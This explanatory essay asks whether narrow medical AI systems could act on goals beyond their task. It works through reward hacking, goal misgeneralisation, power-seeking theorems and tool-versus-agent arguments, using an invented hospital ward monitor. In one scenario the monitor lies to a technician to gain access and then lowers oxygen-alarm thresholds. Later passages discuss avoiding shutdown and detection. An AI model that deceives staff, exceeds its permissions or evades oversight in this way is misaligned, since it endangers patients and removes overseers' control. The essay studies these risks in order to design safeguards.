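# Could task-specific AI systems in medicine and other critical settings act on goals beyond their task?

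## What would count as a narrow AI system acting on a goal beyond its task?

A task-specific, or narrow, AI system is one that people build for or assign to a single defined job, such as estimating a patient's risk of dying, setting the dose of a drug, or renewing a prescription. Doctors and engineers have written a good deal about how to catch the mistakes these systems make. Research on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their designers want, raises the separate worry that a narrow system might form a goal outside its job and act on it without anyone intending this. Ordinary faults can look very similar, so one has to define what would count as a case before asking whether it happens.

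In an invented example, a hospital installs a program called the ward monitor. It reads each inpatient's pulse, blood pressure, breathing rate, temperature and oxygen level, scores the patient's risk of getting worse, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. It also recommends when nurses should take the next measurements. The hospital judges the program by how few alarms the program raises, because the nurses are tired of false ones.

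The parts of this example are real. *Let Sleeping Patients Lie* describes a neural network that predicts whether a patient will stay stable overnight, so that nurses can skip the checks and let the patient sleep. The network uses five vital signs, an early warning score and the patient's age, and its developers used records of about 2.3 million admissions. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* reports that NEWS2, the standard ward score across NHS England, produces many false alarms.

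Some months later, the ward monitor's recorded alarms have fallen by two thirds. The monitor may have become better at telling sick patients from well ones, or nurses may be taking readings less often. If they measure a patient every twelve hours instead of every four, they take two sets of readings a day instead of six. If each set has a 5% chance of setting off an alarm, the expected number of alarms per patient per day drops from 0.3 to 0.1 with no improvement in patients' health. That drop could come from a bug, a badly chosen metric, or a system working towards something the hospital never asked for.

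### Four kinds of system

What a system could do beyond its task depends heavily on what it can observe, what it can output, and what it can change without going through a person.

A fixed predictor is a model that takes in numbers and outputs a number, and its developers finish training it before anyone uses it. One example is eCARTv5, an early warning score for hospital wards. According to *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, the model uses a patient's demographics, vital signs, documentation and laboratory values to predict transfer to intensive care or death within the next 24 hours. Its developers fitted it on 901,491 admissions at seven hospitals. It uses only what is in the record, and it has no effect unless a nurse or doctor reads the score and acts on it.

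A controller acts on the world directly and repeatedly to hold some quantity near a target. A familiar medical example is automated insulin delivery, which combines a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and a control algorithm. *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes* describes how the algorithm predicts the patient's glucose, most commonly 30 to 60 minutes ahead, and then adjusts the background flow of insulin or gives very small doses, often every five minutes. The prediction window is its planning horizon, meaning how far ahead consequences affect its choice of action. In nearly all current systems, the patient still has to enter the carbohydrates in each meal. The device is goal-directed in a limited sense, because it changes its means when circumstances change so as to reach the same end, but it can only change the delivery of insulin.

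Some programs learn to give treatment advice through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, receives a number for each result, and shifts towards the actions that bring higher numbers. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a program trained this way to recommend insulin doses for hospital patients. It practised on a model of how patients' glucose responds, built from a dataset of 12,981 inpatients, rather than on patients themselves. It also learned from doctors' past prescriptions, which kept its doses within a reasonable range. Its doses differed from an expert panel's by 1.18 units on average, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors and 0.95 for senior ones. In a trial with 16 patients and no comparison group, mean daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L. The program receives blood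 tests, medications and past doses, and outputs a recommended dose, which a person then injects.

These kinds overlap. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* describes an insulin controller that uses reinforcement learning, with a limiter on how much insulin it may deliver. Systems outside medicine combined them earlier. In *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019) noted that researchers in data centre cooling and autonomous driving were building systems that keep changing their strategies to achieve a goal. Such a cooling system measures temperatures and adjusts how hard the cooling plant works. A driving system senses the road and moves the car, which leaves much less time for a person to step in.

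A language-model agent is a general language model that works in steps and can use tools such as a browser, a database or email. A company may give such an agent a single job. The nearest well-documented medical case is Doctronic, which renews prescriptions in Utah. The patient picks a medicine he or she already takes and answers clinical questions. If the system finds a refill appropriate, it sends the prescription straight to the pharmacy, and otherwise it can pass the case to a doctor (Semafor, *Utah becomes first US state to test AI prescriptions*, 2026). It therefore has access to a prescription history and a conversation, and can change what a pharmacy dispenses. It covers 190 common medicines, excluding pain drugs, ADHD drugs and injectables, and physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each class (Becker's Hospital Review, *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*). The AI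 completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests between January and September, according to company reports to the state cited in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) calls the system a chatbot, which suggests that it uses a language model but doesn't establish how general that model is.

Whether Doctronic is an "agent" depends on the definition. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* (Thongprayoon, Pesce and Cheungpasitporn, 2026) criticizes medical authors for using the word inconsistently, often for plain predictors, rule-based alerts or chatbots. It reserves the word for software that continuously follows a patient's data and plans and carries out steps towards a clinical objective, within set limits. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026)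 has the loosest of the recent definitions, which requires only one of four features: steps whose results influence later steps, calls to outside tools, memory across steps, or several modules that divide the work. Simply asking a general model a medical question does not qualify.

Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, define an agent much more strictly than the survey does. It must pursue an explicit goal by planning, keep track of context, select tools or actions, evaluate the results and adapt its next steps. A chain of language-model steps is not enough, and they treat the degree of human control as a separate matter. Doctronic probably meets the survey's definition because it sends orders to an outside system. It fails the stricter definition if it runs on a fixed questionnaire that ends in a yes or no.

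In all three reviews, people give the system its goal. *Artificial intelligence in nutritional oncology* contrasts a conventional model, which answers whether a patient is malnourished, with an agentic one, which works to keep the patient's nutrition as good as possible throughout treatment. A system can be fully agentic, as the medical literature uses the word, without pursuing a goal beyond its task.

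### Three senses of "narrow"

People who call a system narrow may mean quite different things, and a good deal of false comfort comes from running them together.

A system is narrow in its training when it has learned only from data for one task. For example, eCARTv5's developers fitted it to ward records and one outcome, so an unusual input could not bring out a hidden skill at writing emails or navigating a computer network.

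A system is narrow in its inputs and outputs when it has few connections to the world. An insulin pump, for example, can only give the patient more insulin or less, however sophisticated its algorithm is. A system can be narrow in this sense regardless of how it was trained. Engineers could put a general-purpose language model behind software that accepts only vital signs and lets through only a whole number from 0 to 100. The model would still have all its other abilities but almost no way to use them.

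A general model that someone has told to do one job is narrow only in its instructions. Baydili and colleagues describe how developers train one large model on broad data, which others then adapt to a particular use by training it further, supplying it with documents, or prompting it. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* lists the parts of a modern agent as a general model, tools, memory, and a set of instructions that define its behaviour and constraints. If the job exists only in those instructions, removing them leaves a model that can still draft letters, write code or discuss tax law. The instructions affect which abilities the model uses, but they do not remove any of its abilities or block access to its tools.

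The ward monitor could be narrow in any of these senses. One supplier might build it like eCARTv5, while another might give a general language model a login to the hospital's record system and a paragraph telling it to watch the ward. Both suppliers could describe the monitor's job in the same way in their brochures.

A second Utah pilot shows why it matters how a limit is enforced. Under its agreement with the state, August AI may refill existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days but may not start new ones or change a dose, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). The limit on dose changes holds whatever the model does if the software has no function for making them, but if that function exists and only the prompt forbids its use, the limit depends on the model following that instruction.

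### Policies, rewards and the goals a system learns

A policy is the rule, usually learned, by which a system chooses an action in each situation. The ward monitor's policy might be to measure again in four hours when a patient of a certain age has certain readings at a certain hour. A reward is the number that training increases, and it stands in for what the designers want. In *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) aimed to reduce deaths among patients with acute breathlessness by training a policy for giving them diuretics, drugs that clear excess fluid. The simplest reward for that aim would go up when a patient survives and down when one dies.

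Few rewards closely track what people care about. A reward is misspecified when a system can raise it without achieving what the designers want. In one of the clearest examples, Challen and colleagues imagined a system that automatically infuses heparin, a drug that stops blood from clotting, and is rewarded for keeping a clotting test within range. The system might learn to give a pulse of heparin just before each test. The results would look good, but the patient's clotting would be out of control between tests.

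In goal misgeneralisation, by contrast, the training reward is correct, but the system learns a different goal that happened to earn the same reward in every situation it met. The difference shows only when the situation changes. Lastly, an instrumental subgoal is something pursued because it helps to reach another goal. For example, a nurse fetches the key to the drug cupboard only to get the drugs. For an AI system, such subgoals would be access, resources or continued operation.

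The heparin machine was one item in a framework of eleven dangers, which Challen and colleagues sorted by when they expected each to matter. The short-term dangers were ordinary weaknesses of predictors: data that drift away from the training data, failure to account for which errors do the most harm, reasoning that nobody can inspect, and confident answers where the model should decline to give one. In the medium term, they expected problems in how people use the system. Busy clinicians stop checking a machine that is usually right, old practice becomes entrenched because the training data contain nothing else, and predictions become self-fulfilling, as when a poor prognosis leads doctors to stop trying to cure a patient.

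Only the long-term group concerns systems that pursue something. The authors took it from a general framework by Amodei and colleagues and translated it into clinical terms. Besides reward hacking, the name they used for what the heparin machine does, it contains three dangers:

- harmful side effects, such as a ventilator that keeps oxygen levels up now at the price of lasting lung damage
- unsafe exploration, such as trying dangerously large doses to see what happens
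- oversight that costs too much to keep up, such as an insulin pump that needs an exhaustive account of every meal

In 2019 they called these issues "merely theoretical in medicine" and thought autonomous systems were a long way from practical use. Software in Utah now sends prescriptions to pharmacies, which is more independence than they expected so soon. Reinforcement learning has advanced more slowly, and *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics*, a review from May 2026, still recommends prospective validation before anyone deploys it in care.

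### A three-part test

An effect counts as an out-of-task intervention if it meets three conditions: it lies outside the system's job, nobody intended it, and it happened because it served an objective the system pursues.

An effect can be judged to lie outside a system's task only if someone has defined the task. The Utah agreement with August AI does this well. *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* treats staying within a defined scope of autonomy as a design requirement for an agent's plans, unless a clinician explicitly approves more. Many hospital tools probably have vaguer descriptions, and people will disagree in good faith about where those tools' tasks end.

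The condition that nobody intended the effect excludes misuse. Semafor reports a concern that patients struggling with addiction could manipulate Doctronic into supplying drugs. That would be a serious failure, but the patient would have intended it. Similarly, a manager who quietly asks the supplier to stop the alarms intends that effect.

The condition about objectives is the hardest to check. It means that the system produced the effect because the effect helped achieve an objective. If it had not helped, the system would have done something else, and if someone had blocked that route, the system would have tended to find another. This condition concerns how the system selects its actions, so it does not require consciousness or ill will, but it does require something inside the system that links its actions to their results.

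Four versions of the ward monitor show how the test sorts cases.

A random error, however dangerous, is a fault and does not count as acting on a goal. For example, a software update might mix up two record numbers, so that the monitor's advice for one patient overwrites a drug order for another. The effect is well outside the monitor's task and nobody wanted it. But it did not advance any goal the monitor might have, and the next mix-up could as easily raise the number of alarms as lower it.

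The next case is a badly chosen target. The supplier trains the monitor's advice with a reward for few recorded alarms, and the monitor learns to recommend twelve-hour gaps between measurements for patients who need four-hour gaps. Designers choose targets like this for mundane reasons. In *Burying the Lead*, Kernahan, Bartels and colleagues (2025) examined published designs for clinical decision tools and found that developers often let the available data decide what the model would predict, which could leave the tool unable to serve its clinical purpose. The monitor's long gaps serve its objective and nobody intended the harm, but the hospital asked it to advise on how often to measure, so the effect stays inside the job. If the job were instead defined as advising the interval each patient needs, the long gaps would fall outside it. But every badly chosen target in medicine would then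 count as a system exceeding its task, and the term would stop being useful. The heparin machine also stays within its task, since it games its test using only heparin.

A monitor that has learned the wrong goal looks the same to the nurses. This time the supplier rewards the right thing, catching deterioration early. In the training hospital, nurses recorded every sign of trouble at once, whether or not a check was due, so the only way to keep a patient's chart free of bad entries was to spot problems early and have them treated. The monitor learned to aim for a clean chart. It then moves to a hospital where nurses chart only at scheduled checks. There the easiest way to keep a chart clean is to schedule fewer checks, so the monitor recommends fewer. It is now pursuing a goal that nobody gave it, which is closer to the original worry. But it does so only through the advice it was supposed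 to give, so its behaviour fails the test. The behaviour would pass only if the monitor had some other way to act and used it.

In the last version, the supplier builds the monitor from a general language model, connects it to the record system and to staff messaging, and tells it to keep recorded alarms low. The monitor finds the page that sets the thresholds for the bedside oxygen sensors, which it doesn't have permission to change. It writes to the night technician, says it is doing routine maintenance, and asks for access. The technician grants it. The monitor lowers the thresholds, so a patient's oxygen has to drop further before a sensor sounds, and the number of alarms falls. This is an out-of-task intervention because the thresholds lie outside the monitor's job and nobody meant it to change them. It is deliberate in the limited sense that the system chose the step because it would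 reduce alarms.

In that story, the hospital gave the monitor an ordinary final objective. The monitor added an instrumental subgoal that was not in its instructions, which was to get access to the settings. A monitor built like eCARTv5 could not have done this because it cannot send messages or open a settings page. It could cause harm only through a wrong score or a badly chosen interval.

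## When does an assigned task give a system a reason to act outside it?

The ward monitor requested access because of the target and the means of acting that the hospital had given it. A system has a reason to act outside its task only in the sense that a step outside the task would raise its score on its objective. Whether a trained network can work out such a step is a separate question that depends on its internal workings.

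### Subgoals that suit almost any goal

Steve Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that some subgoals would be useful to nearly any capable agent, whatever its final goal. Researchers call this idea instrumental convergence. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reviews the subgoals usually proposed. One is continued existence, because an agent that no longer exists can't fetch coffee or make paperclips. Another is keeping its goal intact, because an agent built to make paperclips will make fewer of them if someone changes its goal. The list also includes resources, information, better reasoning and keeping options open.

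The argument is attractive because, if these things help with most goals, one can predict that a capable agent will pursue them even when its goal is unknown.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that Bostrom's formulation joins two claims, that certain things would raise an agent's chance of reaching most goals and that agents will therefore tend to pursue those things. The second claim needs further support because agents usually care about several things at once. Thorstad says that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law. He spends most of the paper arguing against a separate, much stronger claim, that agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. A ward monitor that gets into one settings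 page would be a very small instance of the second claim.

The argument also assumes that the system chooses between means. The early warning score eCARTv5 can score patients only while it is switched on, so staying on is useful for its task. But the model never compares being on with being off, so this has no effect on its scores.

### The ward monitor in numbers

Suppose the monitor's job is to recommend when nurses should take the next readings, and its software rejects any recommended gap between readings that exceeds the ward's maximum. The record system also contains standing orders that fix how often nurses measure each patient. Changing those orders is outside the monitor's job, but the monitor can change them if it first gets access.

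The monitor earns one point for each hour with no recorded alarm. If it gives good advice, it earns an average of 0.90 points an hour. If it changes the orders so that nurses measure patients less often, it earns 0.99 points an hour, because fewer readings mean fewer chances for an alarm. It loses 0.5 points once, because it neglects its advice while getting the access to make this change.

Over T hours, good advice earns 0.90T and the step outside earns 0.99T − 0.5.

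| Hours that count | Good advice | Step outside |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 3.60 | 3.46 |
| 12 | 10.80 | 11.38 |
| 24 | 21.60 | 23.26 |

The two are equal when 0.09T = 0.5, or at about 5.6 hours. The monitor does best by doing its job if its planning horizon is shorter than that, and by changing the orders if it is longer. Its task, skills and permissions are the same in every row.

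Many learning systems have no fixed horizon and instead give each hour slightly less weight than the one before. If each hour has γ times the weight of the previous one, an endless run of hours is equivalent to 1/(1 − γ) hours at full weight. The step outside the task is then worth taking when 0.09/(1 − γ) is more than 0.5, or when γ is above 0.82.

The step might also fail. If the monitor loses only the 0.5 points after a failed attempt, then over 24 hours the attempt is worth making when its chance of success is above about 23%. If the hospital instead switches the monitor off for the whole day after a failed attempt, that chance must be above about 93%. A heavy penalty therefore discourages the step, but it also increases what the monitor gains by avoiding detection.

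Suppose the hospital removes the monitor's ability to change the orders. Good advice is then the best choice at every horizon, but the scoring rule still gives more points for fewer readings. The monitor can score slightly above 0.90 points per hour by recommending the longest gaps its software accepts. This is the badly chosen target described earlier, and it stays within the assigned task. Indirect routes may also remain. If the monitor can message staff, it could persuade a nurse to change the orders. If doing so takes 1.5 points off its score, this route matches good advice at about 16.7 hours and scores higher over 24 hours, by 22.26 to 21.60.

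### What the power-seeking theorem proves

The ward example has one goal and one tempting step. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to prove a result about most goals at once. They use Markov decision processes, simple models of an agent moving between states. Each action leads to a next state, possibly with some chance, and each state has a reward. The discount rate γ sets how much later rewards count, as in the ward example. A policy is optimal if no other policy collects more discounted reward.

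They define the power of a state s as the agent's average ability to collect reward from there, taken over many possible reward functions:

Power(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s, γ) − R(s)]

V is the largest total discounted reward that the agent can collect starting from s. The formula subtracts R, the reward for being in s, because the agent is already in s and can no longer affect that reward. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

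For example, suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A dead end, where the agent must stay forever, has a power of 1/2, because the agent can only get that state's reward, which averages 1/2. If the agent can choose between staying where it is forever and moving permanently to a second state, the power is 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two random numbers.

The proof depends on a symmetry. Suppose a monitor can end up switched off, running on ward A or running on ward B. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these end states in six ways. Being switched off gets the highest reward in two of them, and one of the running states does in the other four. Any assignment that makes switching off best can be turned into one that makes running best by swapping the reward for being switched off with the reward for a running state. With a thousand running states, switching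 off would be best in only one of every 1,001 assignments. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that if one set of options contains a relabelled copy of another set, at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the larger set as favour the smaller.

Such models usually represent shutdown as a single dead end, so the result implies that agents maximising their long-run average reward will tend to avoid it. In the paper's Pac-Man example, the game ends on one final screen if a ghost catches the player, while staying alive leaves thousands of other patterns the game could settle into. Most reward functions on that map therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real score.

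How far ahead the agent looks also matters. When the discount factor γ is 0, the agent considers only the next state. If every state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, a move that leads to many options is then no more likely to be best than one that leads to few.

The theorem applies to optimal policies in models with finitely many states, where the agent can see which state it is in. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that most real tasks are only partly observable and that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal. They expect their conclusions to carry over to more realistic cases but haven't proved it. They also conjecture that agents would gather resources at the expense of others.

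"Most" here counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally, whereas designers choose a reward on purpose, as Turner and colleagues point out. The hospital knows that it rewards the monitor for few recorded alarms. It therefore learns very little from the fact that an equal number of rearranged rewards would favour some other behaviour, and much more from the arithmetic in the table. The theorem would be more useful if the monitor had learned an unknown goal, but even then training would make some goals far more likely than others.

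### Two philosophers on when power is worth seeking

Tarsney defends a modest version of instrumental convergence with fewer assumptions about the agent's goals. His agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events, and it maximises expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Because the agent's goals are unknown, he draws its utilities at random, without favouring any outcome in advance. He defines an agent's power at a point in the tree as the range of probability distributions over outcomes that it can still bring about.

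If one branch of the tree offers everything another does and more, a random agent is more likely to take the richer branch. If the richer branch expands what the agent can do in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to take it, even if doing so carries a small enough risk of a bad outcome. Free access to the standing orders would meet the first, weaker condition, because a monitor with access could still leave the orders alone and carry on as before.

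Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every such pair of options and still predict what random agents will do. Suppose an agent chooses between two branches, each with the same three possible outcomes. The first branch lets it rule out one outcome, leaving the other two with a probability of 1/2 each. The second lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 3/5, leaving the others at 1/5 each. Let good outcomes be worth 1 and bad ones 0. If only one outcome is bad, the first branch is worth 1 and the second 4/5. If only one is good, the first is worth 1/2 and the second 3/5. The better branch depends on the agent's goal, so we can't say in general which gives more power.

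This makes the general thesis a poor guide to the ward monitor. If gaining access loses the monitor half a point, it already faces a trade-off, and predicting its choice requires knowing its objective. Tarsney thinks the thesis is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, since that power would make almost any goal easier to reach. It is much less predictive for agents in a world like ours, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things. A program on a hospital ward is plainly in the second situation.

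Thorstad is more sceptical and raises three objections to using Turner and colleagues' theorem as an argument for catastrophe. The first is that the theorem supports a different conclusion. An agent that avoids shutdown need not try to disempower anyone. "Power" in the theorem means only the ability to achieve one's goals, and those goals could include helping people or saving whales.

His second objection replaces the single off state with what he calls Dreamland, a large network of linked states where the agent does only harmless things like counting sheep and from which it can never return. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem shows that most reward functions favour going in. Either this solves the shutdown problem very easily, or a sophisticated agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, in which case the number of states was never a good guide to its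 choices. I think this is his most damaging objection, because it shows how much the result depends on how the modeller divides the world into states.

An agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. Someone who puts a value of 1 on helping an old lady across the street and −100 on robbing her is not likely to rob her just because those values could have been swapped. Thorstad also thinks a capable system with reasonable training would be unlikely to end up with its values reversed.

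He also discusses the informal argument that misaligned systems will seek power because their rewards or learned goals are slightly wrong. He accepts that such errors occur and that some may escape detection, but sees no good argument that they will grow to a catastrophic size. To illustrate, he asked GPT-4o, a language model, to imagine that it was superintelligent and that its only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. He then asked whether it would infect everyone alive with tumours to speed up its research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But a reply to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what a model does when it has tools and a target.

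These objections hardly apply to a small case like the ward monitor. To act outside its task, it needs only a slightly wrong scoring rule, a long enough horizon and an easy way to change the orders, not a general drive for power or reversed values. Thorstad's bank example shows what could stop it. If the monitor's objective also deducted 0.10 points an hour for the danger of missed deterioration, changing the orders would score 0.89 an hour, which is less than good advice scores, so the change would not be worthwhile over any horizon.

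### Tracing the routes to the reward

A designer rarely has numbers like those in the table. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) offers a test that needs only a causal influence diagram, a drawing of what causes what, made of nodes joined by arrows. One node is the system's decision, some are facts about the world, and at least one is the utility, the quantity that the system maximises.

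For the ward monitor, the main arrows are:

- decision → advice → early treatment → patient's health → recorded alarms → score
- decision → standing orders → number of readings → recorded alarms → score
- patient's age → patient's health

Everitt and colleagues define an instrumental control incentive on a variable X by asking whether it would matter if the decision could influence X separately from everything else. In symbols, there is such an incentive when, for every optimal policy,

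E[U(X_d) | observations] ≠ E[U | observations]

U on the right is the score under the optimal policy. U(X_d) is the score if X took the value that some decision d would give it, while the decision's other effects stayed the same. If changing X alone in this way changes the expected score, influencing X is a way to influence the score.

They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when some path of arrows runs from the decision, through X, to the utility. The standing orders and the number of readings both lie on such a path. So does the patient's health, the route the hospital wants the monitor to use. The patient's age does not, because the monitor would benefit from younger patients but cannot make anyone younger. The distance nurses walk each night is not on such a path either. It is only a side effect, because the monitor's decisions change it but it does not affect the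 score.

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, described the method's purpose as finding which information and points of influence need extra protection. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*, argued that one of the method's earlier definitions overstated the incentives that shape an agent's policy, and introduced a stricter one.

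In the ward example, the diagram lets a designer identify the standing orders as a point to protect before estimating any numbers. But it cannot be used to compare the strength of incentives. The path through the standing orders appears whether one hour counts or twenty-four, although acting outside the task helps the system meet its objective only in the longer case. The designer must also know which arrows to draw, and Everitt and colleagues note that such diagrams are poorly suited to causal relationships that change over time. An arrow is easy to miss when the monitor is a general language model with access to messaging. The diagram above, for example, omits the route in which the monitor persuades a nurse.

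The same test gives a different result for a fixed predictor such as eCARTv5. It was trained on past admissions whose outcomes had already happened, so its scores could not affect them. Scores can influence outcomes once nurses start reading them, but the model does not choose the scores for that purpose.

### Tools and agents

If the problem comes from letting a system act, developers could build systems that only give advice. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) criticised that institute, which worked on the dangers of advanced AI, for neglecting this option. Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave the example of Google Maps, which scores routes and displays the best one for the user to accept or ignore.

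In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would most increase some quantity. The tool then shows a person that action, its likely consequences and some alternatives, while the agent carries the action out. Since displaying a result doesn't increase anything the tool maximises, he saw no reason to expect the tool to trick its user.

Applied to the ward, this prevents the monitor from acting outside its task, because a monitor that can only display a recommended gap cannot change the standing orders. Whether it also protects patients depends on what the monitor displays. A nurse who sees "twelve-hour gap, two thirds fewer alarms" might accept the recommendation, but she would probably refuse if the screen also showed that the gap could delay the discovery of a deteriorating patient by eight hours.

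In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Eliezer Yudkowsky answered on the institute's behalf and renamed the proposal "non-self-modifying planning Oracles". In this debate, an oracle is a system that only answers questions. The new name emphasizes that a tool plans, just as an agent does. *Tools versus agents*, a post from the same discussion, describes a hypothetical system asked to prevent human suffering. The system proposes two plans, one to kill everybody and the other to cure all diseases and make people young and immortal. Anyone could choose correctly between those two, but the choice is difficult when a plan's harm is hard to see, as with the nurse who sees only the number of alarms.

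The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that even safe tools would not stay tools for long, partly for economic reasons. If a person accounts for half of the time a decision takes, better software can at most double the speed of the whole process, so the incentive to remove the person grows as the software improves. People also get worse at checking. Gwern describes chess tournaments in which humans played with computer assistance. The human partners added a good deal at first, but by around 2007 games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick.

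A system that can act can also learn better, because it can choose which data to collect and how to use its computation. This can improve even its predictions. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, first learned to predict the moves of human players, and became superhuman only after it practised by playing against itself. Similarly, a ward monitor that could order an extra reading when its prediction was uncertain would probably learn faster than one that had to wait for the next reading.

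Medicine shows the economic pressure to turn tools into agents. In Utah, physicians review only an initial batch of Doctronic's prescriptions, a planned shift from something closer to a tool towards an agent. But Gwern's argument is about adding actions that serve the job, and a hospital that lets the monitor order extra readings has deliberately widened its job. The danger is that wider permissions make unintended steps easier. If the login that orders readings can also edit standing orders, the penalty for gaining access falls from 0.5 points to nearly nothing. Gwern also allows that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the change, and both are strong in hospitals.

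Eric Drexler disagreed about the economics, arguing in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, as Gwern's essay summarises it, that narrow tools would win out despite the advantages of agency. He also claimed that a system with a bounded task has no use for long-term subgoals, because the task ends before they could help. This bears directly on AI systems used on hospital wards.

The table supports him up to a point. If each recommendation is a separate four-hour task and the monitor gets no credit for anything afterwards, good advice scores higher than the step outside, by 3.60 to 3.46. If the task lasts for a twelve-hour shift, the step outside scores higher. A bounded task can therefore still be long enough to favour acting outside it. The credit must also stop at the task's boundary. Suppose the supplier tests several versions of the monitor and keeps whichever had the fewest alarms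 over a month. Each version may plan only four hours ahead, but the supplier's choice would favour any version whose habits happen to reduce alarms over the month.

### Removing the reason

Designers could therefore shorten the horizon. Insulin controllers already have short horizons, which leave little time for the benefits of an indirect step to outweigh its drawbacks. On the ward, however, a monitor that counts only the next hour gains nothing from preventing a crisis tomorrow. A short horizon also gives less protection when the indirect step has only small drawbacks. If gaining access took 0.05 points off the score instead of 0.5, changing the orders would score higher even over one hour, by 0.94 to 0.90. The trained system may also end up with a different horizon from the one designers wrote into the reward.

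Restricting a system's actions keeps it within its task whatever its time horizon, as long as the hospital finds every way it could act outside that task. This is fairly easy for an insulin pump, which has only one output. It is harder for a language model with a login and a messaging account, because the model might act through anyone who reads its messages. The hospital could let the monitor send only a patient's name, a score and a recommended time, which would leave it little room to persuade anyone, but the hospital would then lose much of what it bought a general model for.

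The third choice is to change the objective so that the system gets no reward for certain kinds of influence. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. The system has an incentive to change its users' opinions, since a more emotional user may be easier to predict. They propose rewarding it instead for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original preferences. The system then gains no reward by changing the user's mind, but it still has a reason to choose posts the user would like.

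The ward version would score the monitor on the alarms that a separate model predicts for each patient under the standard four-hourly readings. Measuring patients less often would no longer raise the score, but treating them better still would. The step outside the task would earn 0.90T − 0.5, which is less than good advice would earn at every horizon.

This only works if the prediction is right. Everitt and colleagues warn that their click model must predict what the original user would click, without including the effects of posts the user has already read. Similarly, if the ward's model learned from patients whom nurses rarely measured, it might treat a lack of readings as a sign of good health, and the monitor would again gain from fewer readings. The new score also creates a path from the monitor's decision, through the patient record, to the predicted number of alarms. The hospital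 would therefore need to keep the prediction model and the readings it uses where the monitor cannot edit them.

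## What would a system need inside it to hold and pursue such a goal?

The ward monitor may never discover a step outside its task, even if that step would raise its score. To find and take it, the monitor would need an objective or something that functions as one, a model of the world beyond its task data, a way to compare possible futures, a means of acting, and persistence over time.

### The five requirements

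An objective can be a line of code such as "minimise alarms", a pattern in the network's internal numbers or a sentence in a prompt, provided that it steers the choice of action. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) gives two marks of a goal: it controls behaviour, and it combines with other goals and with new knowledge. For example, someone who wants to run the Boston marathon and avoid injury can merge the two aims and train accordingly. If a monitor has the objective "few alarms" and learns that fewer readings mean fewer alarms, it will start to favour fewer readings. A network that has only memorised which interval goes with which vital signs would not change its behaviour in response to that fact.

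The monitor's model of the world would have to include the standing orders, how they affect the nurses' rounds, and the login that can change the orders, none of which appears in vital signs. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that does well enough on a sufficiently diverse set of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. An observer can extract this model from the agent's choices, and the better the agent performs, the more accurate the model must be. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments that involve chance and that the agent can only partly observe. But the result doesn't apply to a system that has only ever had one goal. Even for an agent with many goals, it guarantees only a model of the environment of those goals, which need not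 include the hospital's computer network.

Comparing futures means predicting what would follow from several possible actions and choosing one based on those predictions. A monitor that maps each chart directly to an interval makes no such comparison while it runs, even if its training compared millions of intervals.

The system would need a way to act, which may be a login, a messaging account or a nurse who follows its advice. This is the easiest requirement for a hospital to check, because the hospital sets up the connections.

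Persistence matters because most steps outside a system's task take time. While the monitor that wrote to the night technician waited for a reply, something had to preserve its aim. This could be memory inside the network, a file of notes, or an instruction that the system reread at each step. Persistence can also mean carrying on after an obstacle.

The table applies these requirements to the four kinds of system.

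| | Objective | Model of the world | Comparing futures | Channel for action | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed predictor | Prediction error, in training only | Links between chart entries and outcomes | None needed to output a score | Staff who read the score | None between scores, apart from the patient's record |
| Controller | A target that engineers wrote down | How the controlled quantity responds, such as glucose to insulin | Often, over a short horizon | One or a few physical outputs | Recent readings and actions |
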